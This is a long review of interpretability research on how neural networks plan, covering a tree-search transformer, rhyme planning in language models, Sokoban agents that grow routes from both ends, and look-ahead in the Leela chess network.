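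The heads in these layers attend to every edge except those that leave the current node. Each edge they attend to raises the score of its first node and lowers the score of its second. The heads also lower the score of every node already on the path. On the seven-node tree, with the network at node 1, they attend to 3→4, 3→5, 5→6 and 5→7. If each effect changed a score by one, node 3 would score +2, node 5 +1, node 2 0, and all the others −1, so the network would write 3. Node 3 would get the same score if the goal were 2, but the climb would then already have found the goal one edge away.

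The rule cannot decide between two children that both have children. Such cases are less common on long paths, which use most of the 16 nodes and leave few for side branches. Probes for the children of the current node support the timing of this mechanism, with F1 scores of 0 per cent after layer four, 48 after layer five and 98 after layer six. When Brinkmann and colleagues repeated the causal scrubbing but left the contributions of the register positions and the look-ahead rule intact, the model kept most of its performance at all path lengths.

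The climb therefore fails when the goal is more than five edges away, but the network can still solve longer paths. Each node it writes brings the goal one edge closer, so it needs the other two methods only until five edges remain, when the climb is enough. The detailed analysis covers inputs that list the edges from the leaves up to the root. For other orders, Brinkmann and colleagues report only preliminary observations, which suggest similar mechanisms with different register positions.

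### Writing a line toward its rhyme

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported evidence that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead when it writes rhyming couplets. The second line of a couplet has to end in a word that both rhymes and makes sense. The evidence suggests that the model selects this word in advance and chooses the earlier words to lead up to it, rather than selecting a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line.

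Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers used a transcoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a model's activations as features, most of them inactive at any moment and each ideally tied to one concept. At the line break, before the model had begun the second line, they found active features for "rabbit" and "habit". TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that the line ended in "jaguar" when they suppressed the feature for words that rhyme with "it", and in "habit" when they suppressed only "rabbit".

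Suppressing the planned word also changed the words before the rhyme. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model set up "rabbit" with a comparison, but wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" when "rabbit" was suppressed. The timing is further evidence of a plan. When the researchers suppressed both words and injected a feature for "green" at one position at a time, the final word changed only if they did so at the line break. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that, in a sample of 25 poems, injecting a word made the model end its line with that word in 70 per cent of cases, but that the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

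This is a looser kind of backward reasoning than that of the tree network, which derives each node on the path from the one after it. Claude writes its line from left to right, and the planned word makes some of the words before it more likely. In another respect the couplet is closer to search, because the model represents two candidate endings at once and uses one. Representing both does not establish that the model worked out where each would lead and compared them. *Before the Choice* (2026) distinguishes three reasons why a researcher may find alternatives in a model's activations. The model may simply encode how things are related, it may have computed the consequences of each option, or the decoding method may have reconstructed the alternatives itself.

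### How common such planning is

The best-supported cases involve a target only a word or so away. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun that follows. They count a model as planning only if its internal representation of the later word causes it to produce both that word (forward planning) and a context that fits it (backward planning). Among Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the two smallest always wrote "a", and only the largest reliably wrote "an" where it belonged. Removing the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely, even in the middle-sized models that had failed. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*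 (2026) found related evidence using a probe, which predicted the following word from late layers just before the article with about 90 per cent top-5 agreement, far better than at randomly chosen positions.

The evidence that models plan over a whole line of verse is mixed. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, on the carrot couplet. They counted a feature as planning only if it met two conditions: it pointed to a specific later word, and suppressing it early removed that word and changed both the next word and at least one word in between. The model rhymed with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature met both conditions. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, so the model seems to have improvised.

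The same model did plan in some programming tasks. One task asked for the nth tetrahedral number, which is n(n+1)(n+2)/6. When the model opened the first bracket of this formula, a feature for the later "2" was already active. Suppressing that feature led the model to write a recursive formula instead, which failed the tests. The model improvised on other tasks, and sometimes switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next. Suppressing a feature can also disrupt a model's output for reasons unrelated to planning, so Nainani and colleagues set aside cases where the output became nonsense.

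Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reached a different conclusion, calling planning universal. They averaged a model's activations at the end of lines with a target rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference at one position at the end of a new first line. In most models, the second line then took the target rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without the change. To test whether the earlier words in the second line led up to the rhyme, they removed the first line and the second line's final word, then had the model fill in the ending. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance would predict.

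Changing the activations at the last word of the first line gives only weak evidence of a plan, however, because the second line has to rhyme with that word. A model without a plan could attend back to the word when producing the rhyme and pick up the altered sound. Hanna and Ameisen found a circuit of this kind in the larger Qwen-3 models. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the approaching end cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound.

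Steering these models toward a new rhyme also changed the words before it, but the altered words did not suit the new rhyme any better than the originals. A steered model was equally likely to produce the new rhyme after either set of words. This test may understate backward planning, because steering pushes the model toward the rhyme whatever words come before it. Maar and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the first line.

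The two sets of results are compatible if models prepare only the last few words. Hanna and Ameisen found that for some couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model used features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before it wrote "in the night". In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the steering effect to two attention heads, which usually mattered only toward the end of the line. Preparing a short phrase this way would make the intended rhyme easier to recover without the first line, and would not require planning the whole line.

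If a model plans a rhyme before the line begins, as Claude does, the rhyme should depend on activations at the line break and not only on those at the rhyme word. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for this in three families of models. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break. They then replaced the activation there with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this shifted the second line to the other rhyme in up to 63 per cent of samples. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it did almost nothing, while the same change at the rhyme word was highly effective. So only Gemma's output depended on the rhyme information at the line break, though all three models contained it. The estimate for Gemma comes from five pairs of prompts and has a confidence interval of 48 to 78 per cent, but the contrast with the other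 two models is clear.

In Gemma-3-27B, the influence moves from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced this transfer to five attention heads. Passing information about the other rhyme through these heads alone produced about 90 per cent of the full effect.

Jacopin searched for a plan at the line break in four models of at most 2.6 billion parameters and did not find one. Injecting a word there made it the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples and left the rhyme unchanged. Features chosen for their effect on the output might miss a plan stored in another form, so Jacopin also replaced the entire activation at the line break, in every layer, with the activation from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme shifted in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin interprets these results as limiting where the finding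 about Claude applies, not as refuting it.

Accurate endings are not enough to show that a model plans this way. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) reports on a model that had to write a sentence of a given length ending in a given word. For lengths up to ten words, the model almost always wrote exactly the right number, and at 24 words its median error was still below four words. The prompt supplies the final word, so the model does not have to choose a target, and it can keep to the length by tracking how many words remain.

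Hanna and Ameisen suggest that standard training puts little pressure on models to plan. A model that predicts "a" where "an" belongs still receives the correct word before its next prediction, so the mistake does not affect what follows. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own earlier choices, which they expect to create more pressure to plan. The Sokoban networks, which also extend plans backward from a goal, were trained with reinforcement learning.

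## Sokoban agents that build plans from both ends

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a small walled room until every box stands on a target square. The player cannot pull boxes, so a single bad push, for example into a corner, can make the level unsolvable. A good player therefore plans the boxes' routes before moving them. Some recurrent networks that learned the game by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) do this by growing partial routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they join. These networks grow many routes at once and erase those that run into walls or lose out to a stronger competing route.

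### An agent without a planning module

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the type of network behind these findings. Unlike earlier planning agents, it neither runs a search algorithm on an explicit model of the game nor has a structure that copies a particular planning algorithm. It consists mainly of recurrent layers, each with a grid of activations laid out like the board and 32 values for every square. To update a square, a layer multiplies the activations in the 3×3 patch around it by small tables of weights, called kernels, which are the same everywhere on the board. The best-studied version has three layers and performs three rounds of updates, called ticks, per move.

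After a billion training steps, this version solved 99 per cent of new levels of ordinary difficulty. A conventional deep network without recurrence solved 96 per cent, and a network designed to imitate value iteration solved 56 per cent. The recurrent network had trained on levels with four boxes but did almost as well with seven. Its results on harder levels improved by about 5 per cent when Guez and colleagues made it stand still for up to ten moves at the start, which gave it more ticks before it had to act.

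They took these abilities as signs of planning, but deliberately judged planning by what an agent can do and left open what the network computes.

### Routes stored on the squares

Bush and colleagues trained their own network of this type and studied its internals. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They expected a network laid out like the board to store its plan square by square, so they defined two labels for each square. One is the direction in which the player will next push a box off the square, and the other is the direction in which the player will next step onto it. Either label is "never" if no such move follows. The labels can't be read off the current board because they depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers let it finish each level and then labeled the earlier moves.

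Linear probes then predicted each label from the 32 activations at that square alone. For box pushes, the second-layer probe reached F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.93 for the four directions, while the control probe on the raw board scored zero for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. Adding the neighbouring squares to the second-layer probe's input raised its scores by at most about 0.02, so the network keeps what it has computed about a square at that square. Scores for the player's steps were lower, at about 0.82.

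Decoding the labels for the whole board after each tick shows how the plan develops. In Bush and colleagues' examples, routes grew outward from boxes and backward from targets, sometimes several within one tick. The plans also changed before the agent acted on them. In one level, the first plan pushed a box down a short corridor to a target. That push would have blocked the corridor and cut the player off from another box and target. Over the next few ticks, the plan switched to a longer route. In other levels, the first plan sent two boxes to the same target, and later ticks redirected one of them.

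The researchers also added or removed walls partway through some levels. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the plan changed to go around it in all five examples. When removing a wall opened a shortcut, the plan changed in only three of five. The researchers suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching for better ones.

These levels were designed by hand to make the plans easy to see, so they show what the network can do but not how often it does it. A larger test used levels with one box and one target at the far end of a corridor, and a second box next to a second target at the entrance. Pushing the second box onto the nearby target looks good but blocks the corridor. If the network has to trace a route back from the far end to detect this problem, longer corridors should require more ticks, and they did. The agent solved at least half of the levels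 with two-square corridors without extra time, but to do the same with 14-square corridors it had to stand still for three moves, or nine ticks. In the decoded plans, the route grew back along the corridor, and the first push changed once the route reached the entrance.

### Making the agent take the long way

To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at each square of the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an attempt as successful only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route.

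In the third layer, steering worked in 98.8 per cent of the levels where the choice concerned the player's path and 80.6 per cent of those where it concerned a box's route. Random vectors of similar size worked in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent respectively, although the results for the player's path varied widely between vectors. Steering a box's route worked less often in the first layer, in 56.2 per cent of levels, compared with 31.5 per cent for random vectors.

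The same method could improve the agent's play. Bush and colleagues used another set of corridor levels, none of which the agent could solve without extra time. At the entrance, they added the vector for stepping onto the target, which supplied the information that a route traced back from the far end would have provided. The agent then solved levels that it otherwise failed. The intervention had replaced some of the missing computation, which is good evidence that the network uses the decoded routes as a plan.

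### Channels for pushes and kernels that extend them

Probes show where the plan is and that it matters, but not how the network builds it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of that process to individual weights. They studied another network with three layers and three ticks, and found they could read its plan without a probe.

Each of the 32 values at a square belongs to a channel, and a channel can be viewed as a map of the board. The network has 96 channels in its three layers. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, the map shows future moves. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Some path channels are short-term and cover roughly the next ten moves, while others are long-term and cover the period after that, so the network can plan two different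 pushes from the same square. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the earlier one has happened, and then moves to a short-term channel.

To check that the plan is stored there, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what selected channels had carried over from the previous step, leaving only what the network could recompute from the current board. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. The gap is not explained by the number of channels, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced the share by 41.3 per cent. Editing the box channels produced the intended change of move in 86.3 per cent of cases, compared with 82.5 per cent when the group had used probes. For the channels that store the player's own steps, the rate was 53.2 per cent, compared with 20.7 per cent with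 probes. The researchers think the probes did worse because they also relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

Individual channels hold the plan, so the kernels between them show how it grows. One set of kernels responds to the board and starts a route by activating squares next to boxes and targets, and another set extends the route. In a "box right" channel, the forward kernel passes activation one square to the right, where a box lands after a push in that direction. The backward kernel passes activation one square to the left, where the box must have been before the push. Turn kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, but their weights are smaller, so routes tend to run straight until something stops them.

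A simplified formula shows how these parts combine. Let R(x) be the value of "push right" at square x, where x − 1 and x + 1 are the squares to its left and right. Leaving out the gates that keep activations within bounds, an update looks roughly like this:

R_new(x) = R(x) + a·R(x − 1) + b·R(x + 1) + T(x) − w·S(x) + E(x).

The terms with a and b are the forward and backward extensions. T(x) is the smaller contribution from routes that turn at or near x, and S(x) is the total for the other directions at the same square, which the network subtracts. E(x), which comes from the board, is positive next to boxes and targets and negative at walls. The kernels that build a route can also erase it, so the formula has no separate step for deletion. If R(x + 1) is negative because of a wall at x + 1, the backward term lowers R(x), and the next update lowers R(x − 1).

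### A small level, step by step

In the level below, walls also surround the whole room, and the player starts at a1.

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | free | free | wall | wall | wall |
| 2 | free | box | free | wall | wall |
| 3 | free | free | wall | wall | wall |
| 4 | free | free | free | free | target |

The box can go right from b2 to c2, but it gets stuck there. The solution is to push it down twice, to b4, and then right three times, to e4. Suppose that "right" starts slightly stronger than "down" at b2, and that routes grow by one square per round. The table lists the squares from which each partial route would push the box.

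| Round | Right from the box | Down from the box | Back from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | b2 | b2 | d4 |
| 1 | b2, c2 | b2, b3 | c4, d4 |
| 2 | b2, c2, with a negative value at d2 | b2, b3 | b4, c4, d4 (the routes join) |
| 3 | b2, after the negative value cancels c2 | b2, b3 | b4, c4, d4 |
| 4 | none, after b2 weakens and "down" suppresses it | b2, b3 | b4, c4, d4 |

The two useful partial routes join in round 2, because a push down from b3 leaves the box on b4, where the route from the target begins. Another push down from b4 would hit the bottom wall, which also produces a negative value. But "down" at b3 gets support from the target's side, because the value for "right" at b4 feeds back through a turn kernel to b3, one of the squares the box could have come from. The route to the right has no support beyond c2, so the negative value from the wall at d2 erases it. When that negative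 value reaches b2, "right" falls below "down" there, and the competition between directions removes it.

The complete route remains: down at b2 and b3, then right at b4, c4 and d4. Other channels convert it into steps for the player, who must stand at b1 for the first push and later walk around to a4.

The real network works less neatly, since routes can advance several squares per move and all these processes overlap. But Taufeeque and colleagues observed the same sequence in a 20×20 level. A route grew backward from the target and went straight on at a fork, because the straight kernels are stronger than the turn kernels, then turned and ran into a wall. A negative value spread back to the fork, and the other branch took over and joined the route coming from the box. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the blocked route survived and the plan went through the wall.

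They repeated this test on 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan lost more than half its strength in one step and a neighbouring square had a negative value. Reversing the sign of the neighbour prevented the loss in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-term channels, but in only 48.9 per cent in the short-term ones. A lower figure is expected in the short-term channels because their negative values also come from competition between directions and from rules that avoid hopeless pushes. Still, the evidence that negative values prune plans is stronger for the distant parts of a plan.

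### How one route wins

When two routes are open, competition between directions determines which one stays active. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right or right and then down. Both routes appeared at first with similar strength, but within two moves the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the weights through which the two directions inhibit each other, both routes stayed active. Only short-term channels compete like this, so a plan for the near future does not erase one for later.

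The route with the stronger activation is not always the shorter one. In another level, one route to the target was 13 squares long and the other 7. When the researchers started the network with all but two squares of each route filled in, it chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one. The activations therefore don't measure the length of a route. The network usually chooses short routes because they connect first and then suppress the rest. A later section considers whether choosing the stronger activation amounts to evaluating plans by an objective.

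This mechanism may also explain why the agent in Bush and colleagues' experiments sometimes ignored a new shortcut. A connected route can suppress a better one that has not yet grown far enough to compete.

### Compared with textbook bidirectional search

Bush and colleagues describe the procedure as resembling parallelized bidirectional search. As in the textbook version, partial solutions grow from both ends until they meet. Taufeeque and colleagues add that the extension kernels contain part of a transition model, a search algorithm's record of what each action leads to, because they encode where a box lands after each push. The network learned this without being trained to predict the next board.

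The network's path channels hold directions on squares, and every layer updates all the squares at once. A textbook search from both ends works instead with complete arrangements of the player and all the boxes, and keeps a queue of these states at each end. An empty 8×8 room with four boxes has about 38 million such states. Neither team found these queues in the network, or a series of complete imagined boards.

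Planning this way takes much less computation, because the network can work on the routes of four boxes at once without considering every combination of their positions. But the routes may not fit together. The network can plan to send two boxes to the same target, which a textbook search could never do because no legal arrangement has two boxes on one square. The network then has to repair the plan. It usually does, but *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, an earlier study by Taufeeque's group, describes a level in which the agent kept pushing one box onto a target, removing it and putting another in its place.

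A textbook search also keeps its records until it finishes, and a breadth-first search from both ends can guarantee a shortest solution. The network has no such guarantee, and it continues to revise its routes while the agent is moving.

The earlier study concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. It defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. It found no plans that existed at the same time and no value attached to each. The number of extra steps the network needed for a level was also only weakly related to the number of states that A* had to examine. The later work on path channels found rival plans and a way of choosing between them. It did not find a separate score for each complete plan, because the competition takes place between directions on individual squares. By the group's own definition,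 the case for search is therefore stronger than it was but still incomplete.

### What extra steps add

A route can grow only so far in one tick, so reaching a distant target may take several moves' worth of computation. The earlier study measured the benefit of extra time on levels of medium difficulty. When the agent stood still for the first six moves, it solved 6.9 per cent of all levels that it had otherwise failed and failed 2.2 per cent that it had otherwise solved. The net gain was just under five percentage points, close to what Guez and colleagues had found. Beyond 16 extra moves, performance fell slightly.

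The extra time helped most on harder levels with longer solutions. In the levels that the agent solved only with the extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early when it lacked that time. This fits the corridor experiment, in which the agent made a tempting first push because the route that would have ruled it out was not yet long enough.

The agent also gains time without being forced to wait. At the start of some levels, it walks in a circle back to the same square without touching a box, although every move reduces its reward. Making the agent stand still for six moves eliminated about 75 per cent of these early circles. During the circles, the F1 score of the decoded plan improved by 0.96 percentage points per move, compared with 0.60 at the same stage of other levels. After retraining in a version of the game that penalized standing still less than walking,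 the network replaced many of the circling moves with waiting. Some circles may be accidental, but these results suggest that training rewarded the agent for delaying until it had a better plan.

Networks without recurrence cannot benefit in this way, because they compute everything from scratch at each move and have to build the whole plan in one pass through their layers. The earlier study found that such a network also represents its future pushes, but that its plan does not improve from one move to the next. Consistent with this, *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) reports that recurrent Sokoban agents did best with two to four layers per move, while agents without recurrence continued to gain from more. The best recurrent agent, with four layers, also outperformed the best non-recurrent one, which had eight.

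The ability to use extra time appears early in training. Bush and colleagues saved copies of their network throughout the first 50 million of its 250 million training moves. Copies whose plans a probe could read more accurately also gained more from waiting. In the network Taufeeque and colleagues studied, the inhibition between directions was in place after 19 million of two billion training moves.

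### Where the account is incomplete

Taufeeque and colleagues used their description to explain and correct a known failure, a harder test than explaining successes. The network was trained on 10×10 boards, and the earlier study had found that it could solve simple zigzag levels only up to 15×15. It failed on larger ones because the activation in the path channels faded as a route grew longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the routes by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags of up to 25×25. Larger factors could make the plan unstable, and on one very large board it got stuck in a loop and could no longer backtrack.

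The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which can save steps. The known mechanisms explain how each box gets a route but not how the network decides when to switch between boxes. This is a large gap, because the order of moving boxes is often what makes a Sokoban level hard. The mechanisms also don't explain why small changes that should not matter, such as moving the player by one square, can change which route the network chooses. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, although these seem to contribute little.

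The main mechanisms do not seem to be specific to one training run. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar path channels and extension kernels in four more networks they had trained separately, and most of these also had the same pattern of competition. However, all the networks had the same design and played Sokoban. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a network without recurrence and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but nobody has traced those plans to the weights in comparable detail.

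Sokoban may also favour this method more than most tasks do. Its boxes and targets are visible from the start, so a network can begin routes at both ends. Bush and colleagues point out that in many environments it is hard to say which states a backward search should start from.

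## Chess networks and the difference between stored answers and search

The Sokoban networks compute a plan for the current level and revise it as they go. A network that answers in a single forward pass may not need to plan, because training can compute results in advance and store them in the weights. This is called amortized computation, because a large amount of computation is done once, during training, and spread over every later use.

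Stored results are hard to tell from planning in chess networks. The strongest networks learn from the output of a search program but can choose a good move in one forward pass. Researchers disagree about whether such a network looks ahead itself or has only learned to recognize the kinds of moves that a search would find.

### Three ways to produce an answer

Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, describes methods that learn to predict the solutions to problems that keep recurring in similar forms. They can be many orders of magnitude faster than solving each problem from scratch. In chess, solving from scratch means taking a position s, estimating the value of each legal move by looking ahead, and playing the best one. An amortized method starts with many positions s₁, s₂, … for which a search has already found good moves a₁, a₂, …, and chooses the weights w that minimize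 the total error

Σᵢ L(f_w(sᵢ), aᵢ),

where f_w(sᵢ) is the network's output for position sᵢ and L measures how far it is from aᵢ. After that, a new position costs only one run of the network. The essay *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, calls the first approach direct optimization and gives Monte Carlo tree search as the classic example.

The formula does not specify what the network computes internally. Suppose a network correctly completes "226 − 68 =". It may have stored the answer, 158, because this problem was in its training data. It may combine rules of thumb, such as one that favours answers between 150 and 180 for numbers of roughly this size and another that favours even answers when both numbers are even. Or it may work out the answer at run time, for example by subtracting column by column and borrowing when needed.

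Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that language models mostly do arithmetic by rules of thumb. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough for correct answers. The researchers matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to simple rules, including one that responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180. Each rule slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit it, and the right answer scores highest because it fits many rules. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

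A network that relies on stored answers would fail on problems it had not seen, so new problems can reveal whether it does. Rules of thumb and run-time computation can both solve new problems, so telling them apart requires intervening on the network's internals. If a network subtracts column by column, its activations should contain the borrow, and changing the borrow should change the next digit by one. If it relies on many separate rules of thumb, removing one should mainly harm its performance on the problems that rule covers. The distinction is less clear when the rules are general and feed into one another, because a long enough chain of such rules is itself a procedure.

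### A network trained on the results of search

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that combines Monte Carlo tree search with a neural network. The network's policy output gives a probability for every legal move, and these probabilities guide the search. The network is trained to match the share of visits that the search gave each move. If the search visited a move 930 times out of 1,000, the network learns to give it a probability of 0.93. Without the search, the network can still play by choosing its most probable move.

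In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) compared the policy network's play with and without search. Alone, the network had a tournament rating of 2292 and solved 88.6 per cent of 10,000 puzzles. With 400 search simulations per move, its rating rose to 2858 and it solved 99.6 per cent of the puzzles. One forward pass therefore achieves much, but far from all, of what the search does.

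Stored answers cannot explain this level of play. Ruoss and colleagues trained their own transformer, with 270 million parameters, to predict how the chess engine Stockfish would rate each move. It solved 95.4 per cent of the puzzles, although only 1.33 per cent of their starting positions were in its training data. Among smaller networks with the same number of parameters, puzzle accuracy rose from 54.7 per cent with two layers to 81.3 per cent with 16, but did not improve further with 32. More layers would help a network follow longer lines of play, as they do in path merging, but they would also let it apply more complicated rules, so this result is compatible with both explanations.

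### Signs of look-ahead

The first detailed evidence of look-ahead came from Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied a Leela transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, using only its policy output. The network keeps a separate vector for each of the 64 squares, and a move's final score depends only on the vectors for the squares where the piece starts and lands. The researchers therefore expected the network to store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

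In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. They count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, h4 should influence its decision to move the knight to g6.

They selected puzzles that simple rules were unlikely to solve. Starting from 900,000 puzzles, they discarded any in which a much weaker network gave more than 10 per cent probability to one of the winning player's moves. From the rest, they kept those in which Leela gave each of these moves at least 50 per cent and the weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent. That left 22,500 puzzles with a mostly forced line of play that Leela could find and the weak network could not.

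For each puzzle, the researchers made a corrupted version by adding or removing a pawn or moving one piece, choosing a change that made Leela abandon the winning move but hardly affected the weak network. They then patched activations from the corrupted position into the original one, one square and one layer at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Among squares not involved in the first move, the third move or the corruption, the largest effect averaged 0.55. In later layers, the influence shifted to the square where the first move lands.

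Attention head L12H12, in layer 12, helps explain this shift. It often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. The researchers set the attention weight between these two squares to zero and left the head's other 4,095 weights unchanged. In more than a tenth of puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by over 1.5, equivalent to its probability dropping from 50 per cent to 18. Removing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

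They also found heads whose attention follows how a particular piece moves, including 29 for rooks. If the third move would put a rook on h4, the rook heads could supply information about what it would attack from there. To test this, the researchers blocked information leaving the third move's landing square in the heads for the relevant piece. They left the link back to the piece's starting square intact, so the network could still represent the third move. In 60 per cent of the puzzles tested, the log odds of the right first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other pieces, or information from a random square, had little effect.

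Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move by comparing the vector at the first move's landing square with the vectors at all other squares. It was right 92 per cent of the time, against 15 per cent for the same probe on a network with random weights.

The evidence is strongest for sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent before selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. In the selected puzzles where the reply lands on a different square, most effects were weaker, and the single weight in L12H12 mattered less than the rest of the head. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. They tested only one line of play per puzzle, so they did not establish that the network compares lines.

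### Recognizing a tactic that spans several moves

The same results could come from a network that recognizes tactical patterns. *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?*, which criticizes the look-ahead interpretation, uses the knight sacrifice as an example. The network could learn that moving a knight to g6 is often right when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen is ready to move to the h-file. To apply this rule, it would not have to represent the position after the sacrifice or consider any other move.

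The rule would still have to use information about h4, because the rook needs to reach that square safely. Corrupting h4 would therefore stop the network from recognizing the pattern. An attention head would have to bring the information to g6, where the network scores the knight move. A probe could recover the rook move because the pattern used to select the sacrifice also determines what follows. The critic argues that a correct answer implies that the network has processed the relevant information, so finding that information inside the network does not show whether it came from following the moves or from recognizing the pattern.

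Another participant replied that stored answers and search differ in degree. A network might learn a rule for these exact squares, or a slightly more general rule that also covers similar positions elsewhere on the board. As the rules become more general, the network needs fewer of them and has to combine them more often at run time.

The experiment with the piece heads is difficult to explain by a single stored pattern. It removed information about what the piece could do from the square it would reach on the third move. This information mattered, which suggests that the network uses general knowledge of how the piece moves to work out some consequences of a future move. Even if the network recognizes the tactic by combining smaller patterns, such as one that describes a rook's attack from h4, using them to find the effect of a future move is a limited form of look-ahead.

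### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis of Leela to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. For the seventh move, the effects were small, and a probe did only slightly better than it did on a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of how far the network can look ahead.

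The size of the effect depended on which moves landed on the same square. A future move mattered most when the two moves before it had landed on the same square, as when the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. It mattered less when all three moves landed on different squares, and least when the player recaptured on the square the opponent had just moved to. Cruz found the same ordering for the third and fifth moves, and a weaker version of it for the seventh. L12H12 also responded to these patterns at different depths, and in some puzzles it carried information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's square.

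One head does similar work at several depths, which would be unexpected if the network had memorized each tactic as a whole. This counts against the narrowest version of the pattern account. However, a general search procedure should be able to follow a line whether or not two moves share a square. L12H12 also mattered more in lines ending in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, mattered more in other lines. The network seems to have several reusable mechanisms for common kinds of sequences, rather than one that treats all sequences alike.

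Cruz also tested whether the network evaluates more than one line of play. The test needed positions with two plausible first moves, each followed by a fairly predictable reply and third move, with landing squares distinct enough to separate their effects. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met these and the other conditions. Disrupting the third move's square on one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move. L12H12 carried information back along each line separately.

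This is the most direct evidence against the idea that Leela follows only one line, but it does not establish that the network compares where the lines lead. The policy output turns scores into probabilities that add up to one, so lowering one move's score raises the probability of the others. If two moves each have a probability of 50 per cent and the score of one falls by 1, the other rises to 73 per cent. Two independent pattern detectors, each supporting its own move, would produce the same effect. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

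### Winning moves that the network discards

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) report in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that Leela often does something close to abandoning a forced checkmate after finding it. A network that reliably compared lines by their outcomes should not do this. The paper uses a version of the logit lens, a method that shows what a network would output if its later layers contributed nothing, to get a ranking of moves after every layer.

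When these intermediate versions of the network played against one another, the rating was 993 after layer 5 and only 1082 after layer 10, then rose to 1356 after layer 12, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. The sharp improvement begins at about the depth where L12H12 carries information back from future moves, which fits the look-ahead account. The layers also changed which move ranked highest, rather than only raising confidence in one choice. In one puzzle, the network first ranked queen moves highest, then captures, then checks, then a quiet rook move, and the winning knight sacrifice only at the end. Up to the middle layers, the ranking of moves had almost no correlation with the final one.

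In other puzzles, the network preferred the winning move at an intermediate layer but not at the final one. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using criteria close to those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They kept only puzzles in which the network gave each later winning move more than 50 per cent probability when shown the position where that move was due. In 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the right move with a quiet one. About 46 per cent ended in checkmate, and roughly half of these were mates in two.

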